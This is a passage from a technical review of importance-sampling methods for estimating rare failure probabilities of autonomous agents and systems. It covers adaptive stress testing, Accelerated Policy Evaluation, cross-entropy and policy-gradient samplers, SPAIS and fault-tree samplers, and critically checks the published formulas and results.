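| All disturbances equally likely | 5.0% | −5.29 | 3.3% | −7.37 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.9% | −0.45 | 0.27% | −0.44 |
| Dynamic programming | 16.7% | −0.66 | 22.2% | −0.95 |

The log-likelihood measures how plausible the disturbances in the collisions were under the nominal law, and values closer to zero mean more plausible disturbances. Making all disturbances equally likely produced many collisions, but their disturbances were very implausible. Dynamic programming produced more collisions, with disturbances nearly as plausible as those in nominal runs.

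With exact values, every run that could still end in a collision would end in one. The rates of 17% and 22% therefore suggest that the approximate values were far from exact, unless many of the starting positions were safe whatever the other drivers did. Corso and colleagues left estimating the failure probability to future work, so the paper does not show how well the sampler measures risk. The collisions were also common enough to estimate by plain simulation, which would need about 12,400 runs with two cars and 91,000 with five for a relative error of 10%. The 2022 paper concludes that dynamic programming samplers do not scale to larger state spaces.

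### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues gave the tester much less control. In their 2018 experiments, the tester chose only the starting condition, which was the track shape for a simulated car or the initial pose of a simulated humanoid, and could neither change nor observe any later randomness. This is the one-step problem above with the starting condition as the only disturbance, and they prove the square-root rule for it.

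The rule needs a function $f(x)$ that predicts the chance of failure from each starting condition $x$. (Here $x$ is only the start of a run.) Given this predictor, the estimator works as follows:

1. Draw a starting condition from its nominal distribution.
2. Accept it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and otherwise draw again.
3. Run the agent from the accepted condition. If it fails, add $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$ to a running total.
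4. After all the runs, divide the total by their number and multiply by the average of $\sqrt{f}$ over many nominal draws.

Only the third step uses the simulator, so rejecting thousands of harmless conditions takes almost no computation. The tester can also replace the square root with another power. A higher power may work better if the predictor overestimates the risk, and a lower power if the predictor underestimates it.

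Training the predictor is the hard part because the final humanoid agent rarely fell. Running it for as many episodes as its training took would produce only about three falls. The researchers instead used failures that earlier versions of the agent had produced during training. They trained a neural network to take the starting condition, the agent's stage of training and the amount of random noise in its actions, and predict whether the run would fail. They then set the stage and noise inputs to match the final agent.

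This works if weak and strong agents have trouble with the same starting conditions. Suppose the true risk is $g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ measures the difficulty of the condition and $h$ the weakness of agent $\theta$. An agent that fails a thousand times more often then provides a thousand times as many failures for learning $g$. Even large errors in $h$ do no harm, because for a given agent they only multiply $f$ by a constant, which does not change the proposal.

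The predictor reduced computing time as well as the number of episodes. Finding one humanoid fall took an expected 77 hours with random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor. Even including the 70 minutes needed to train the predictor, the total time was 61 times shorter than with random testing.

The researchers also used the estimator to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Plain simulation had found no failures in 36 of them by the end of the test, so it could not rank those 36. The predictor quickly identified the weak versions and led to a choice more than three times as reliable as the one made with plain simulation. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so simply picking the last version would not have been safe.

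If the final agent fails in a way that its predecessors did not, the predictor may give those conditions a very low risk, and the sampler will rarely select them. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that a limited number of runs will then often give an estimate that is too low. Training on weaker agents helps somewhat, because it tends to make the predictor overestimate risk. For the humanoid, they also used a model that compares each pose with its 32 nearest neighbours in the training data and predicts a higher risk when the pose is unlike any of them. In both tasks the estimates agreed with long reference simulations, so the predictors had not missed any major group of failures.

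Controlling only the start of a run also limits the gain. The search picked the starting pose with the highest predicted risk out of 10,000 random ones, and the agent still fell only about once in 33 runs. The other runs ended without a fall partly because of errors in the predictor and partly because of randomness later in the run, which a tester can influence only by choosing disturbances at every step.

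## Accelerated Policy Evaluation, 2021

ASA corrects its sampler after every step, so in principle it could choose disturbances throughout a run. But it needs a table of all the states and the probability of every transition. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) loosened both requirements in *Accelerated Policy Evaluation with Adaptive Importance Sampling*, with a method called Accelerated Policy Evaluation (APE). They rewrote ASA for simulators in which the tester controls only the disturbances, then replaced its tables with fitted models that can handle continuous states. Xu and colleagues followed this short workshop paper with a version at the robotics conference IROS in 2022, which added several practical changes and tested APE on much rarer failures.

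### The tabular algorithm

APE treats nature as a second agent. In state $s$ the tested agent picks an action $b$, nature draws a disturbance $a$ from the nominal policy $\pi(a \mid s,b)$, and a fixed rule determines the next state $s'$ from $s$, $b$ and $a$. Because the step has no other randomness, sampling disturbances in proportion to value can remove all variance. The tester learns a disturbance policy $q(a \mid s,b)$ instead of a distribution over next states, which is easier when disturbances have few dimensions. In one driving test, a state has twelve numbers and a disturbance has three.

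After each step, the tabular algorithm corrects its estimate $u(s)$ of the value and then the probability of the disturbance it has just drawn:

$$u(s) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,u(s) + \eta\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s,b)}{q(a \mid s,b)}\,\bigl[\,r(s,s') + u(s')\,\bigr],$$

$$\tilde q(a \mid s,b) = \max\left\{\pi(a \mid s,b)\,\frac{r(s,s') + u(s')}{u(s)},\ \delta\right\}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\delta$ is the floor. The algorithm then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. These are ASA's updates with disturbance probabilities in place of transition probabilities.

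Xu and colleagues describe the ratio $\pi/q$ as an approximation that becomes exact if the agent is deterministic. For the value table, though, it is correct on average even if the agent acts at random. If $\rho(b \mid s)$ is the agent's own policy, the average target is

$$\sum_b \rho(b \mid s) \sum_a q(a \mid s,b)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s,b)}{q(a \mid s,b)}\,[\,r + u(s')\,] = \sum_b \rho(b \mid s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s,b)\,[\,r + u(s')\,],$$

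which is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The cost of a random agent is extra variance. APE leaves the agent's choices unaltered, so no disturbance policy can remove the randomness they add.

### What the convergence theorem covers

The theorem in the later paper covers only the tabular case. Xu and colleagues state that the value table converges to $v$ and the disturbance policy to the zero-variance law. The convergence of the value table follows from the proof for ASA. But the update contains a floor, so the policy converges to the floored law that Ahamed and colleagues derived for ASA, not exactly to the zero-variance law.

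This mistake matters little in practice. If $\delta$ is a hundredth of the smallest nominal probability, each floored disturbance gets at most a hundredth of its nominal probability, so their total probability at each step is at most 1%. As in ASA, the value table converges to $v$ with or without the mistake.

For fitted models, Xu and colleagues give an argument that falls short of a proof. They divide the continuous state space into small cells and treat the fitted function as an imperfect version of a table with one entry per cell. Let $F$ be the Bellman averaging step for the cells, $v_h$ the exact solution on the cells, and $\alpha < 1$ the factor by which $F$ shrinks distances. Suppose learning settles on a function $u$ that changes by at most $\varepsilon$ when $F$ is applied to it. Then

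$$\lVert u - v_h\rVert \le \lVert u - F(u)\rVert + \lVert F(u) - F(v_h)\rVert \le \varepsilon + \alpha\,\lVert u - v_h\rVert,$$

so the error is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\alpha)$. Smaller cells bring $v_h$ closer to $v$.

The argument assumes that the fitting error stays below a fixed $\varepsilon$, which is the hardest part to guarantee. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption may fail and that Q-learning with fitted functions does not always converge. The bound also limits absolute error, so it shares the weakness of ASA's bound for constant step sizes. If the failure probability is $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$, $\varepsilon$ has to be well below one in a million, even though the same function must also fit values close to 1 in states just before a crash. When runs are long, $\alpha$ is close to 1 and $\varepsilon$ has to be even smaller.

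### Fitted models for the values and the disturbances

The scalable version replaces the value table with a Gaussian process. This statistical model stores observed state-value pairs and predicts a new state's value by combining the stored values according to how similar their states are to the new one. Each state dimension has an adjustable length scale that sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. APE stores its one-step weighted targets, $(\pi/q)[r + u(s')]$, as the values.

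The workshop paper also considers a neural network for this task. Xu and colleagues note that neural networks make predictions with little computation but can forget what they learned earlier, and that they perform poorly on unbalanced data, such as thousands of safe steps for each failure. A Gaussian process learns from fewer examples but takes longer to make each prediction.

However, the model is awkward for very small probabilities. Suppose the true value at the starting state is $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$ and the model gives a weight of one in a million to a stored crash, which has value 1. That alone adds an error of 59%. The model can also predict a negative value, which makes the policy update meaningless.

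A conditional normalizing flow replaces the table of disturbance probabilities. It draws a random vector $z$ from a simple distribution with density $p_Z$, such as a normal distribution, and passes it through an invertible function $g_\theta$ that depends on $s$ and $b$. The result is the disturbance $a = g_\theta(z)$, with density given by

$$\log q_\theta(a \mid s,b) = \log p_Z(z) - \log\left|\det \frac{\partial g_\theta}{\partial z}\right|.$$

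APE needs samples to run the simulator and densities to compute the weights, and a flow provides both. A flow can also represent a distribution with several peaks, for example if both hard braking and hard acceleration cause crashes.

A single step shows how dangerous one disturbance, $a_n$, turned out to be, so the update formula gives the desired density $\tilde q(a_n)$ at that point only. To get a target for the whole distribution, APE adds a narrow bump to the current flow:

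$$q_{\text{target}}(a) = \frac{q_\theta(a) + \beta\,\mathcal{N}(a;\, a_n, \sigma)}{1+\beta}, \qquad \beta = \sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma\,\bigl[\,\tilde q(a_n) - q_\theta(a_n)\,\bigr].$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is a normal density centred on $a_n$ with a small standard deviation $\sigma$. In one dimension its peak is $1/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$, so before rescaling the target has height $\tilde q(a_n)$ at $a_n$. If the desired density is lower than the current one, $\beta$ is negative and the added term lowers the density near $a_n$.

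The constant in $\beta$ is wrong for disturbances with more than one dimension. In $d$ dimensions the peak is $(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)^{-d}$, so the constant should be $(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)^{d}$. The disturbances in all the continuous experiments have two or three dimensions. In two dimensions with $\sigma = 0.01$, the published formula would make the bump 40 times too high.

The flow then learns by minimizing the divergence $D(q_\theta \Vert q_{\text{target}})$, which reverses the order used in the cross-entropy method and can make a model concentrate on only some of the target's peaks. A flow based on a normal distribution gives every disturbance a positive density, but no floor $\delta$ keeps that density from becoming arbitrarily small. The importance weights can therefore become arbitrarily large, which the convergence proof for the table does not allow.

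### Changes that made training work

When failures are very rare, the later version starts from a disturbance policy with a larger variance than the nominal one. This "warm start" makes the first failures occur sooner, and testers can design it using their knowledge of the system.

The Gaussian process receives new data at every step but readjusts its length scales only occasionally, because frequent readjustment made training unstable. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of stored pairs, so APE stops collecting data once it has enough. In the workshop version, the algorithm recalculated every stored target from its newest values. The later version calculates each target once and keeps it, so errors from early in training remain in the data.

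Updating the flow after every step caused several problems. The flow fitted the latest state at the expense of all the others, the updates took a lot of computation, and most steps earned no reward to learn from. Xu and colleagues therefore wait until a run fails and then spread its reward back over all its steps. If the run fails at step $\tau$, step $n$ gets the reward

$$\hat r_n = \gamma_r^{\,\tau-n}, \qquad 0 < \gamma_r < 1,$$

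which takes the place of $r$ in the policy target.

Unlike ASA, the scalable version cannot improve its sampler until a run ends in failure, so the warm start is essential when failures are very rare. If it started from the nominal policy and the failure probability were $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$, the first policy update would come after an average of about 590,000 runs.

Spreading the reward also changes what the sampler learns. In a state with value $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$, ten steps before a crash, with $\gamma_r = 0.9$, the step gets a reward of 0.35, so the new target is about 205,000 times the nominal density. The zero-variance law would multiply the nominal density by $v(s')/v(s)$, which may be close to 1 if the step barely changes the probability of failure. For a one-dimensional disturbance with a nominal density of 1, setting $\sigma = 0.01$ makes $\beta$ about 5,100 and puts 99.98% of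 the target's probability in the bump. The target then depends far more on whether this run failed than on how likely failure was after the disturbance.

To limit how far a single failure can move the flow, the algorithm also averages the flow's new parameters with the old ones after each update, and it stops training the flow once the share of failing runs is "satisfactory". The final sampler therefore depends on when the tester decides to stop, and no theorem covers this version of the algorithm.

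### Nominal or current policy in the target

The policy target multiplies a density by $[r + u(s')]/u(s)$, and it matters a great deal whether that density is the nominal policy or the sampler's current policy. In the workshop paper it is clearly the nominal policy, because Xu and colleagues use the same symbol for the numerator of the importance weight. The notation in the later work is ambiguous. It has a separate symbol for the nominal policy in several places and uses the old symbol for the learned policy in the experiments, but still calls the old symbol the "ground truth policy" when explaining the target. The density is probably still the nominal policy, which is the only reading consistent with the theory.

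With the nominal policy, exact values and the true rewards, the target is the zero-variance law. Once the sampler reaches it, $\beta$ is 0 and the sampler stops changing.

With the current policy, every round multiplies the probabilities by the values again. After $k$ rounds with exact values, the probability of disturbance $a$ is proportional to $\pi(a \mid s)\,[\,r + v(s')\,]^k$. This equals the ideal distribution after one round and overshoots it in later rounds. In state 2 of the five-state machine, a repair has nominal probability 0.9 and ideal probability 0.09. After two rounds its probability is 0.0011, and after three it is about 0.00001. Before long, every simulated run goes straight to failure by the route 1-2-3-4 and has weight 0.001, so the estimate has no spread between runs but is 18% below the true value of 1/820.

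Reward-weighted regression, a closely related reinforcement learning method, behaves in the same way. The agent repeatedly refits its policy to its own actions, weighted by the rewards that followed. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that, without function approximation, this leads to the optimal policy. If the reward is 1 for failing, the optimal policy makes the system fail as often as possible, which suits falsification but not estimation.

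### Results on the grid world

The first experiment tested the tabular version in Minigrid, a simple grid world. An agent trained with deep Q-learning had to reach a green square while a block of lava moved at random. At each step the lava had a small probability of moving up, where it could stop the agent. The agent's probability of failure was about $4 \times 10^{-3}$ from each of three starting positions.

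| | Plain Monte Carlo | APE |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates from the three starts ($\times 10^{-3}$) | 3.99, 3.93, 4.00 | 3.90, 3.94, 3.94 |
| Standard deviations ($\times 10^{-3}$) | 0.38, 0.47, 0.50 | 0.24, 0.23, 0.17 |
| Episodes | 19,306 | 552 |
| Transitions | 78,300 | 8,884 |

APE needed 35 times fewer episodes but only about nine times fewer transitions, because its episodes averaged 16 steps instead of four. The number of transitions is the better measure of how much computation is needed.

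APE and plain Monte Carlo each stopped when its estimate had varied by less than 1% over 2,000 steps, so they reached different accuracies. The formula for plain Monte Carlo predicts a relative error of 11% after 19,306 episodes, and its observed errors were between 10% and 13%. APE's errors were between 4% and 6%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 100,000 episodes, or 400,000 transitions, to reach 5%. At equal accuracy, APE therefore needed about 45 times fewer transitions, a larger reduction than the published comparison suggests.

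### Results with continuous states

The other experiments used the scalable version, with five random seeds per method. In the two intersection tests, the agent drives at constant speed through an unprotected left turn while another car approaches. The disturbance sets the coefficients of the rule that controls the other car's acceleration. In LunarLander, a standard reinforcement learning task, a hand-written controller must land a spacecraft on a pad. The disturbance is an error in the two engine commands. This error changes once a second and nominally has a standard deviation of 0.1.

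| Test | Failure probability | Numbers in a state | Numbers in a disturbance | APE runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection-v0 | $6.34 \times 10^{-2}$ | 12 | 3 | 44% |
| LunarLander | $1.30 \times 10^{-3}$ | 8 | 2 | over 13% |
| Intersection-v1 | $1.70 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2 | 2 | 75% |

Xu and colleagues compared the scalable version with plain Monte Carlo, tabular APE and the tabular cross-entropy method. For the two tabular methods, they divided states and disturbances into small intervals. In Intersection-v0, the scalable version's estimates varied less than those of tabular APE but were no better than plain Monte Carlo's. The lack of improvement over plain Monte Carlo is unsurprising, since one plain run in 16 ends in a crash.

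In the intersection tests, the cross-entropy sampler produced an even higher share of crashes than APE but greatly underestimated their probability. The researchers suspect that it explored too little and concentrated on one failure mode. They take APE's high share of failures as evidence that its sampler is close to the zero-variance law, but this inference is unsafe because a sampler that misses other failure modes can also produce a high share of failures.

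In LunarLander, APE's estimate settled after about 1,500 steps, while plain Monte Carlo's was still fluctuating. The tabular methods did poorly, which the researchers attributed to the number of dimensions. Failure in this environment includes crashing, flying too far away and taking too long, so a high failure rate does not necessarily mean many crashes. One entry in the published results is arithmetically inconsistent, so small differences between the methods' LunarLander results are not reliable.

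### The rarest case

Intersection-v1 is the main evidence that APE works when failures are very rare. The workshop paper used a much easier version of this test, with a crash probability of about 0.001. According to the workshop poster by Xu and colleagues, 9% of APE's runs crashed on that version, 90 times the nominal rate. The later version of the paper lowered the crash probability to $1.70 \times 10^{-6}$, and 75% of APE's runs crashed. Learning began from a warm start, so only part of the increase over the nominal rate came from the learned changes.

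The learned policy made the other car accelerate at the beginning of a run and then drive almost normally, and it did much the same with every seed. But the test uses a simple state that contains only the relative position of the two cars, while the twelve-number states of Intersection-v0 also include speeds and headings. Because the other car's speed varies, no function of relative position alone can give the exact probability of a crash.

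The estimates were poor. Their bias was $+1.08 \times 10^{-6}$, which puts their average at $2.78 \times 10^{-6}$, and their standard deviation was $2.88 \times 10^{-6}$, so a typical error was larger than the true probability. With five seeds, the standard error of the average is $2.88 \times 10^{-6}/\sqrt{5} = 1.29 \times 10^{-6}$, so the apparent bias could be due to chance. The large spread still leaves little confidence in any single estimate.

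Methods that returned zero scored better than APE on the paper's own combined measure of error. This can happen because a method that always reports zero has no variance. With a bias of $-1.70$, in units of $10^{-6}$, its root-mean-square error, which combines bias and standard deviation, is 1.70. APE's is $\sqrt{1.08^2 + 2.88^2} = 3.08$. Plain Monte Carlo would almost always report zero here, because 1,000 plain runs have a 99.8% chance of containing no crash.

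Zero's smaller error does not make it the better estimate. A method that always reports zero gives the same answer for a car that crashes once in a thousand runs as for one that never crashes. Its absolute error is smaller here because an underestimate can be off by at most $1.70 \times 10^{-6}$, while an overestimate can be off by much more. Dividing by the true probability gives relative errors of 100% for zero and 181% for APE, so the ranking stays the same. A score based on the logarithm of the estimate would reverse the ranking, because it gives zero an infinite penalty. It would also penalise an estimate ten times too low as much as one ten times too high.

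Xu and colleagues compare APE's roughly 1,000 episodes with 1,762,193 for plain Monte Carlo, which they describe as the number needed for a 95% confidence interval. But their formula, $\log(0.05)/\log(1-\mu)$, gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. Measuring the probability to within 10% would take about 59 million plain runs, but APE did not come close to that accuracy. Plain Monte Carlo would match APE's standard deviation after about 205,000 runs, so APE needed about 200 times fewer runs for the same accuracy. This comparison leaves out the simulations used to choose the models' settings by random and grid search.

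The sampler may have been much better than the estimates. APE reports the fitted value at the starting state, with whatever error the Gaussian process has, instead of freezing the flow and averaging new weighted runs. If a share $\nu$ of the runs fail, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_q[w^2 f]}{\mu^2} \ge \frac{1}{\nu}.$$

With $\nu = 0.75$, the relative variance per run is at least 1/3, so 1,000 frozen runs could have a relative error as low as 1.8%, but only if all the failing runs had nearly equal weights. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, also learn a state-dependent disturbance policy, but they calculate the failure probability from the weighted runs and do not need a fitted value function.

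## Training samplers by cross-entropy and policy gradients, 2021 onwards

A tester can learn a sampler without first learning a value function. The ideal sampling distribution $q^*$ is the distribution of failing runs, so the tester can adjust a disturbance policy until its runs resemble the failures seen so far. The tabular cross-entropy method did this by counting transitions in weighted failing runs. If the policy is a neural network instead of a table, the tester fits it by gradient descent.

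### The cross-entropy gradient

Let $q_\theta(a \mid s)$ be a disturbance policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$. As in the tabular method, the aim is to minimize the divergence $D(q^* \Vert q_\theta)$ from the ideal law. With runs simulated from the current proposal $q$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta D = -\frac{1}{\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_q\Bigl[\,w(x)\,f(x) \sum_n \nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(a_n \mid s_n)\Bigr].$$

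The simulator's own transition probabilities drop out because they do not depend on $\theta$. The unknown $\mu$ only rescales the step size.

Each failing run makes its own disturbances more likely, in proportion to its weight, and safe runs have no effect. Policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning use the same formula with a reward in place of $w f$. Without the weight, the reward would be $f$ alone, and the sampler would learn to cause failures as often as possible. With the weight, a kind of failure that the sampler produces twice as often counts half as much each time, so its total influence stays the same.

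If one run in 50,000 fails, a first batch of 200 runs will almost certainly contain no failure, and the gradient will be zero. The tester therefore begins with an easier target. This requires a score $R(x)$ for how close a run came to failing, with failure meaning $R(x) > \gamma$. In round $k$ the threshold is

$$\gamma_k = \min\{\gamma,\ \text{the score that a fraction } \rho \text{ of the batch exceeds}\},$$

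where $\rho$ is called the elite fraction. Take a pendulum that fails when it leans past 45 degrees, and let $\rho$ be 10%. The first round might count every run that leans past 12 degrees as a failure. The sampler learns to produce such runs, so the top tenth of the next batch leans further, and the threshold rises until it reaches 45 degrees. The final estimate counts only true failures. The procedure works well only if near misses resemble failures, since otherwise the early rounds steer the sampler towards the wrong runs.

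### Two directions of divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric. The forward divergence $D(q^*\Vert q)$ averages over failing runs, so it becomes very large if the sampler hardly ever produces some of them. The reverse divergence $D(q \Vert q^*)$ averages over the runs that the sampler produces, so it ignores failures that the sampler never produces. Suppose a sampler perfectly reproduces one failure mode, which has a share $c$ of the failure probability, and omits all the others. The forward divergence is then infinite, but the reverse divergence is only $\log(1/c)$, which is 0.69 when $c = 1/2$.

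For example, suppose a run has a single disturbance and the values causing failure form two equal peaks, centred on $-4$ and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The tester fits a single normal distribution. Minimizing the forward divergence gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 4.1, which covers both peaks. Many samples fall between the peaks and are wasted, but 140 runs still give a relative error of 10%. Minimizing the reverse divergence places the distribution on one peak. Almost every run then contributes $\mu/2$, so the tester reports half the true probability with an error bar close to zero.

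The cross-entropy methods all use the forward divergence, while the flow in Accelerated Policy Evaluation uses the reverse. The forward divergence gives only limited protection against missing failure modes, because the tester has to estimate it from simulated runs, and a mode absent from those runs adds nothing to the gradient.

### Forcing a failure at the lowest cost

The reverse divergence also links rare-event sampling to control theory. Suppose a sampler $q$ makes every run fail. On its runs, $q^*(x) = p(x)/\mu$, and therefore

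$$D(q \Vert q^*) = D(q \Vert p) - \log\frac{1}{\mu}.$$

The left-hand side is never negative, so $D(q\Vert p)$ is at least $\log(1/\mu)$, and only the ideal law attains this minimum. If a controller pays for every departure from the nominal law, $-\log\mu$ is thus the lowest price of a guaranteed failure. The same holds at each step. With $h$ equal to 1 on the failure set, 0 at safe endings and $v$ elsewhere,

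$$-\log h(s) = \min_q \sum_{s'} q(s,s')\left[\log\frac{q(s,s')}{p(s,s')} - \log h(s')\right].$$

In the five-state machine, the minimum of the control objective is $\log 820 = 6.71$, attained by the ideal law. A sampler that always steps up has a value of $\log 1000 = 6.91$. This is only 3% above the minimum, but the sampler's estimate is 18% too low, as calculated earlier. A nearly optimal controller can therefore miss part of the failure probability.

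Hartmann and colleagues use this link for diffusions, which are systems that move continuously under random noise. Their controller pushes the system, with a penalty of half the square of the push. If $W$ is the total cost of a run, $-\log \mathbb{E}[e^{-W}]$ is the smallest achievable average of $W$ plus this penalty, and the best push gives a zero-variance estimate. The theorem assumes bounded costs, so a failure probability is a limiting case because it needs an infinite cost for runs that end safely. They acknowledge that the control problem may look harder than the original, but it lets them use numerical methods developed for control, including least-squares regression and deep learning.

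Rose, Mair and Garrahan (2021) also apply reinforcement learning to sampling rare trajectories. According to Corso and colleagues, this approach requires choosing state transitions freely. The formula for $-\log h$ depends on the same assumption. A tester who controls only some of the randomness may have no way to guarantee a failure.

### Policy-gradient and value-based samplers

The two algorithms that Corso and colleagues published in 2022 change only the disturbances. The policy-gradient version simulates a batch of 200 runs, sorts them by score, sets the threshold, takes a gradient step and repeats the process with the new policy. The final estimate averages the weighted outcomes of all the batches, and it is unbiased because each batch's policy is fixed before the batch begins.

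The value-based version instead learns $Q(s,a)$, the probability of failure after disturbance $a$ in state $s$, and fits the policy to $\pi Q/v$. It updates after every 20 runs and keeps up to 64,000 past samples for reuse. It can compute the policy directly from $Q$ when there are only a few possible disturbances, but for continuous disturbances it trains a policy that draws each one from a normal distribution.

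A normal distribution has one peak, so both algorithms can also train several policies at once. With $M$ of them, the weight of a run is

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} q^{(m)}(x)}.$$

Dividing by the average of the proposals prevents a run from getting a huge weight when it is unlikely under the policy that produced it but likely under another. In the two-peak example, placing one proposal on each peak gives almost every run the weight $\mu$. After each batch, the algorithm assigns each run to the policy most likely to produce it and updates each policy using only the runs assigned to it.

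The test system was a simulated pendulum, which a simple rule controls to keep it upright while random torques disturb it for 20 steps. It can fall left or right, so there are two failure modes. The failure probability was $2.53 \times 10^{-5}$ with five possible torques and $1.96 \times 10^{-5}$ with normally distributed ones. Each trial used 50,000 runs, in which plain simulation would produce about one fall on average. The table shows the average absolute error over ten trials, as a percentage of the reference probability.

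| Method | Five torques: 1 proposal | 2 | 4 | Continuous torques: 1 proposal | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 99 | – | – | 103 | – | – |
| Cross-entropy, same proposal in every state | 51 | 62 | 52 | 52 | 25 | 34 |
| Policy gradient | 22 | 18 | 11 | 51 | 10 | 14 |
| Value-based | 43 | 35 | 37 | 56 | 30 | 34 |

With continuous torques and one proposal, the policy-gradient estimates were 51% too low on average, and the spread between trials was only 2 percentage points. The sampler tended to find one direction of fall and miss the other, even though it was minimizing the forward divergence. Adding a second proposal, which specialized in the other direction, cut the error to 10%. With five torques, a single proposal did fairly well, probably because a distribution over five values can favour hard pushes in both directions.

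The reference value for continuous torques came from five million plain runs, which contained about 98 falls, so its relative error is about 10%. The test therefore cannot show an accuracy much better than that.

The value-based algorithm did worse than the policy gradient in every column. Each of its proposals targeted both directions of fall rather than specializing in one. Corso and colleagues think reusing old samples is the likely cause.

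### What did not help

Policy-gradient methods usually reduce noise by subtracting a baseline, a learned estimate of the average outcome from each state, from each run's reward. On the pendulum, the baseline made the estimates much worse, raising the error from 10% to 93% with continuous torques and two proposals. Corso and colleagues suggest that a neural network has trouble representing such small values. They also started the value functions at 0.1, about 5,000 times the failure probability. If the baseline also started there, the amount subtracted was at first far larger than the quantity it was meant to correct.

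Defensive sampling, which adds the nominal law to the set of proposals, did not help overall either. It raised the error of the two-proposal policy gradient from 10% to 21% with continuous torques and from 18% to 32% with five torques. It reduced the error of the value-based algorithm with four proposals, but by less than the spread between trials. Including the nominal law limits how large the weights can become, but that law almost never produces a failure, so the runs drawn from it contributed little.

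Training the policies to imitate the nominal distribution before the first batch usually helped. With two proposals and continuous torques, it cut the value-based algorithm's error from 60% to 30%. Neither algorithm worked in early tests with high-dimensional disturbances.

### Long runs with many disturbances

Weights become very uneven in long runs, so a single failure can dominate the cross-entropy gradient. SPAIS, the state-dependent sampler that Delecki and colleagues introduced in 2024, selects runs instead of weighting them during training. It keeps a fixed number of runs and simulates a new candidate for each in every round. The candidate $x'$ replaces the stored run $x$ with probability

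$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\tilde w(x')}{\tilde w(x)}\right\},$$

where $\tilde w$ is the importance weight times a smoothed version of $f$ that is slightly positive for near misses. The stored runs can therefore move towards failure before any run fails. The policy then learns from all the stored runs equally. The final estimate uses the ordinary weights and counts only true failures.

The researchers tested SPAIS on four systems with failure probabilities between $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $7 \times 10^{-5}$, again in ten trials of 50,000 runs each.

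| Average absolute error (%) | Pendulum | Car at a pedestrian crossing | Aircraft collision avoidance | F-16 ground collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 81 | 28 | 54 | 74 |
| Cross-entropy, same proposal in every state | 53 | 22 | 26 | 113 |
| Policy gradient | 47 | 41 | 91 | 94 |
| SPAIS | 6 | 9 | 18 | 9 |

The F-16 problem has 200 steps with six disturbances each, or 1,200 random numbers per run. Plain simulation would need about 1.5 million runs for a relative error of 10%, about 30 times as many as SPAIS used. The comparison with the policy gradient may be unfair, because the paper does not state how many proposals that method used. The policy gradient's error of 47% on the pendulum is close to its earlier result with a single proposal.

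SPAIS found falls in both directions using a single normal distribution in each state. It learned to push left when the pendulum leaned left and right when it leaned right, so small random movements at the start of a run decided which way the pendulum fell. A policy whose distribution has one peak in every state can therefore produce several failure modes, provided the failure modes can be told apart from the state as they develop.

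### Samplers built from fault trees

Engineers often know which combinations of broken parts make a system fail, and a sampler can use this knowledge instead of a neural network. Chennetier, Chraibi and colleagues took this approach in *Adaptive Importance Sampling Based on Fault Tree Analysis*, for industrial systems whose physical quantities follow fixed equations while components break and get repaired at random times. The ideal sampling distribution doubles the rate of a breakage or repair that would double the chance of system failure if it happened immediately.

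Their main example is a pool that cools spent nuclear fuel. It has 15 components, including three cooling lines and four power supplies. Failure means that the water level drops from 19 to 16 metres within 3,600 hours. To approximate $v$, they use

$$u(s) = \exp\Bigl[\bigl(\theta_1 + \theta_2 + \dots + \theta_{\beta(s)}\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $\beta(s)$ measures how much of the system is damaged. The square makes the sampler favour each further breakage more strongly than the last. Only ratios of $u$ matter, so it does not have to be a probability.

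The simplest choice for $\beta$ is the number of broken components. A better choice is the number of minimal path sets that contain at least one broken component. Minimal path sets are the smallest groups of components that can keep the system running. The pool has eight of them, and it can fail only when each contains a broken component. A third choice is based on the proportion of broken components in each of the 69 minimal cut sets, the smallest groups that cause failure when all their components break.

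The researchers fit the parameters by minimizing the forward divergence, reusing the runs from all earlier rounds. They do not need a rising threshold because their starting parameters make breakages common. They prove that the parameters converge to the best ones in the family and that the estimate's error becomes normally distributed. The proof requires bounded rates, a bounded $u$ and a unique best set of parameters. The remaining variance depends on how well the family can represent $v$.

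| Sampler for the pool | Runs | Estimate ($\times 10^{-5}$) | 95% interval ($\times 10^{-5}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 10,000,000 | 1.77 | 1.51–2.03 |
| Broken components | 10,000 | 1.79 | 1.37–2.22 |
| Path sets | 10,000 | 1.99 | 1.96–2.03 |
| Cut sets | 10,000 | 1.50 | 1.10–1.90 |

The path-set sampler reduced the variance by a factor of more than 10,000. But its interval does not overlap the cut-set interval, so at least one of them misses the true value. For a more reliable version of the pool, 10,000 runs of the path-set sampler gave an estimate of $3.8 \times 10^{-7}$, but nobody has checked this with plain simulation.

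The intervals can be too narrow, as happened on a smaller system with five redundant components. With 1,000 runs, the path-set sampler's interval was $3.8$ to $5.9 \times 10^{-5}$, below the interval of $6.2$ to $7.2 \times 10^{-5}$ from ten million plain runs. In discussing the pool, Chennetier and colleagues note that poor parameters in the early rounds tend to produce weights that are too small, which makes the spread look smaller than it is.

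### Diffusion models that generate failures

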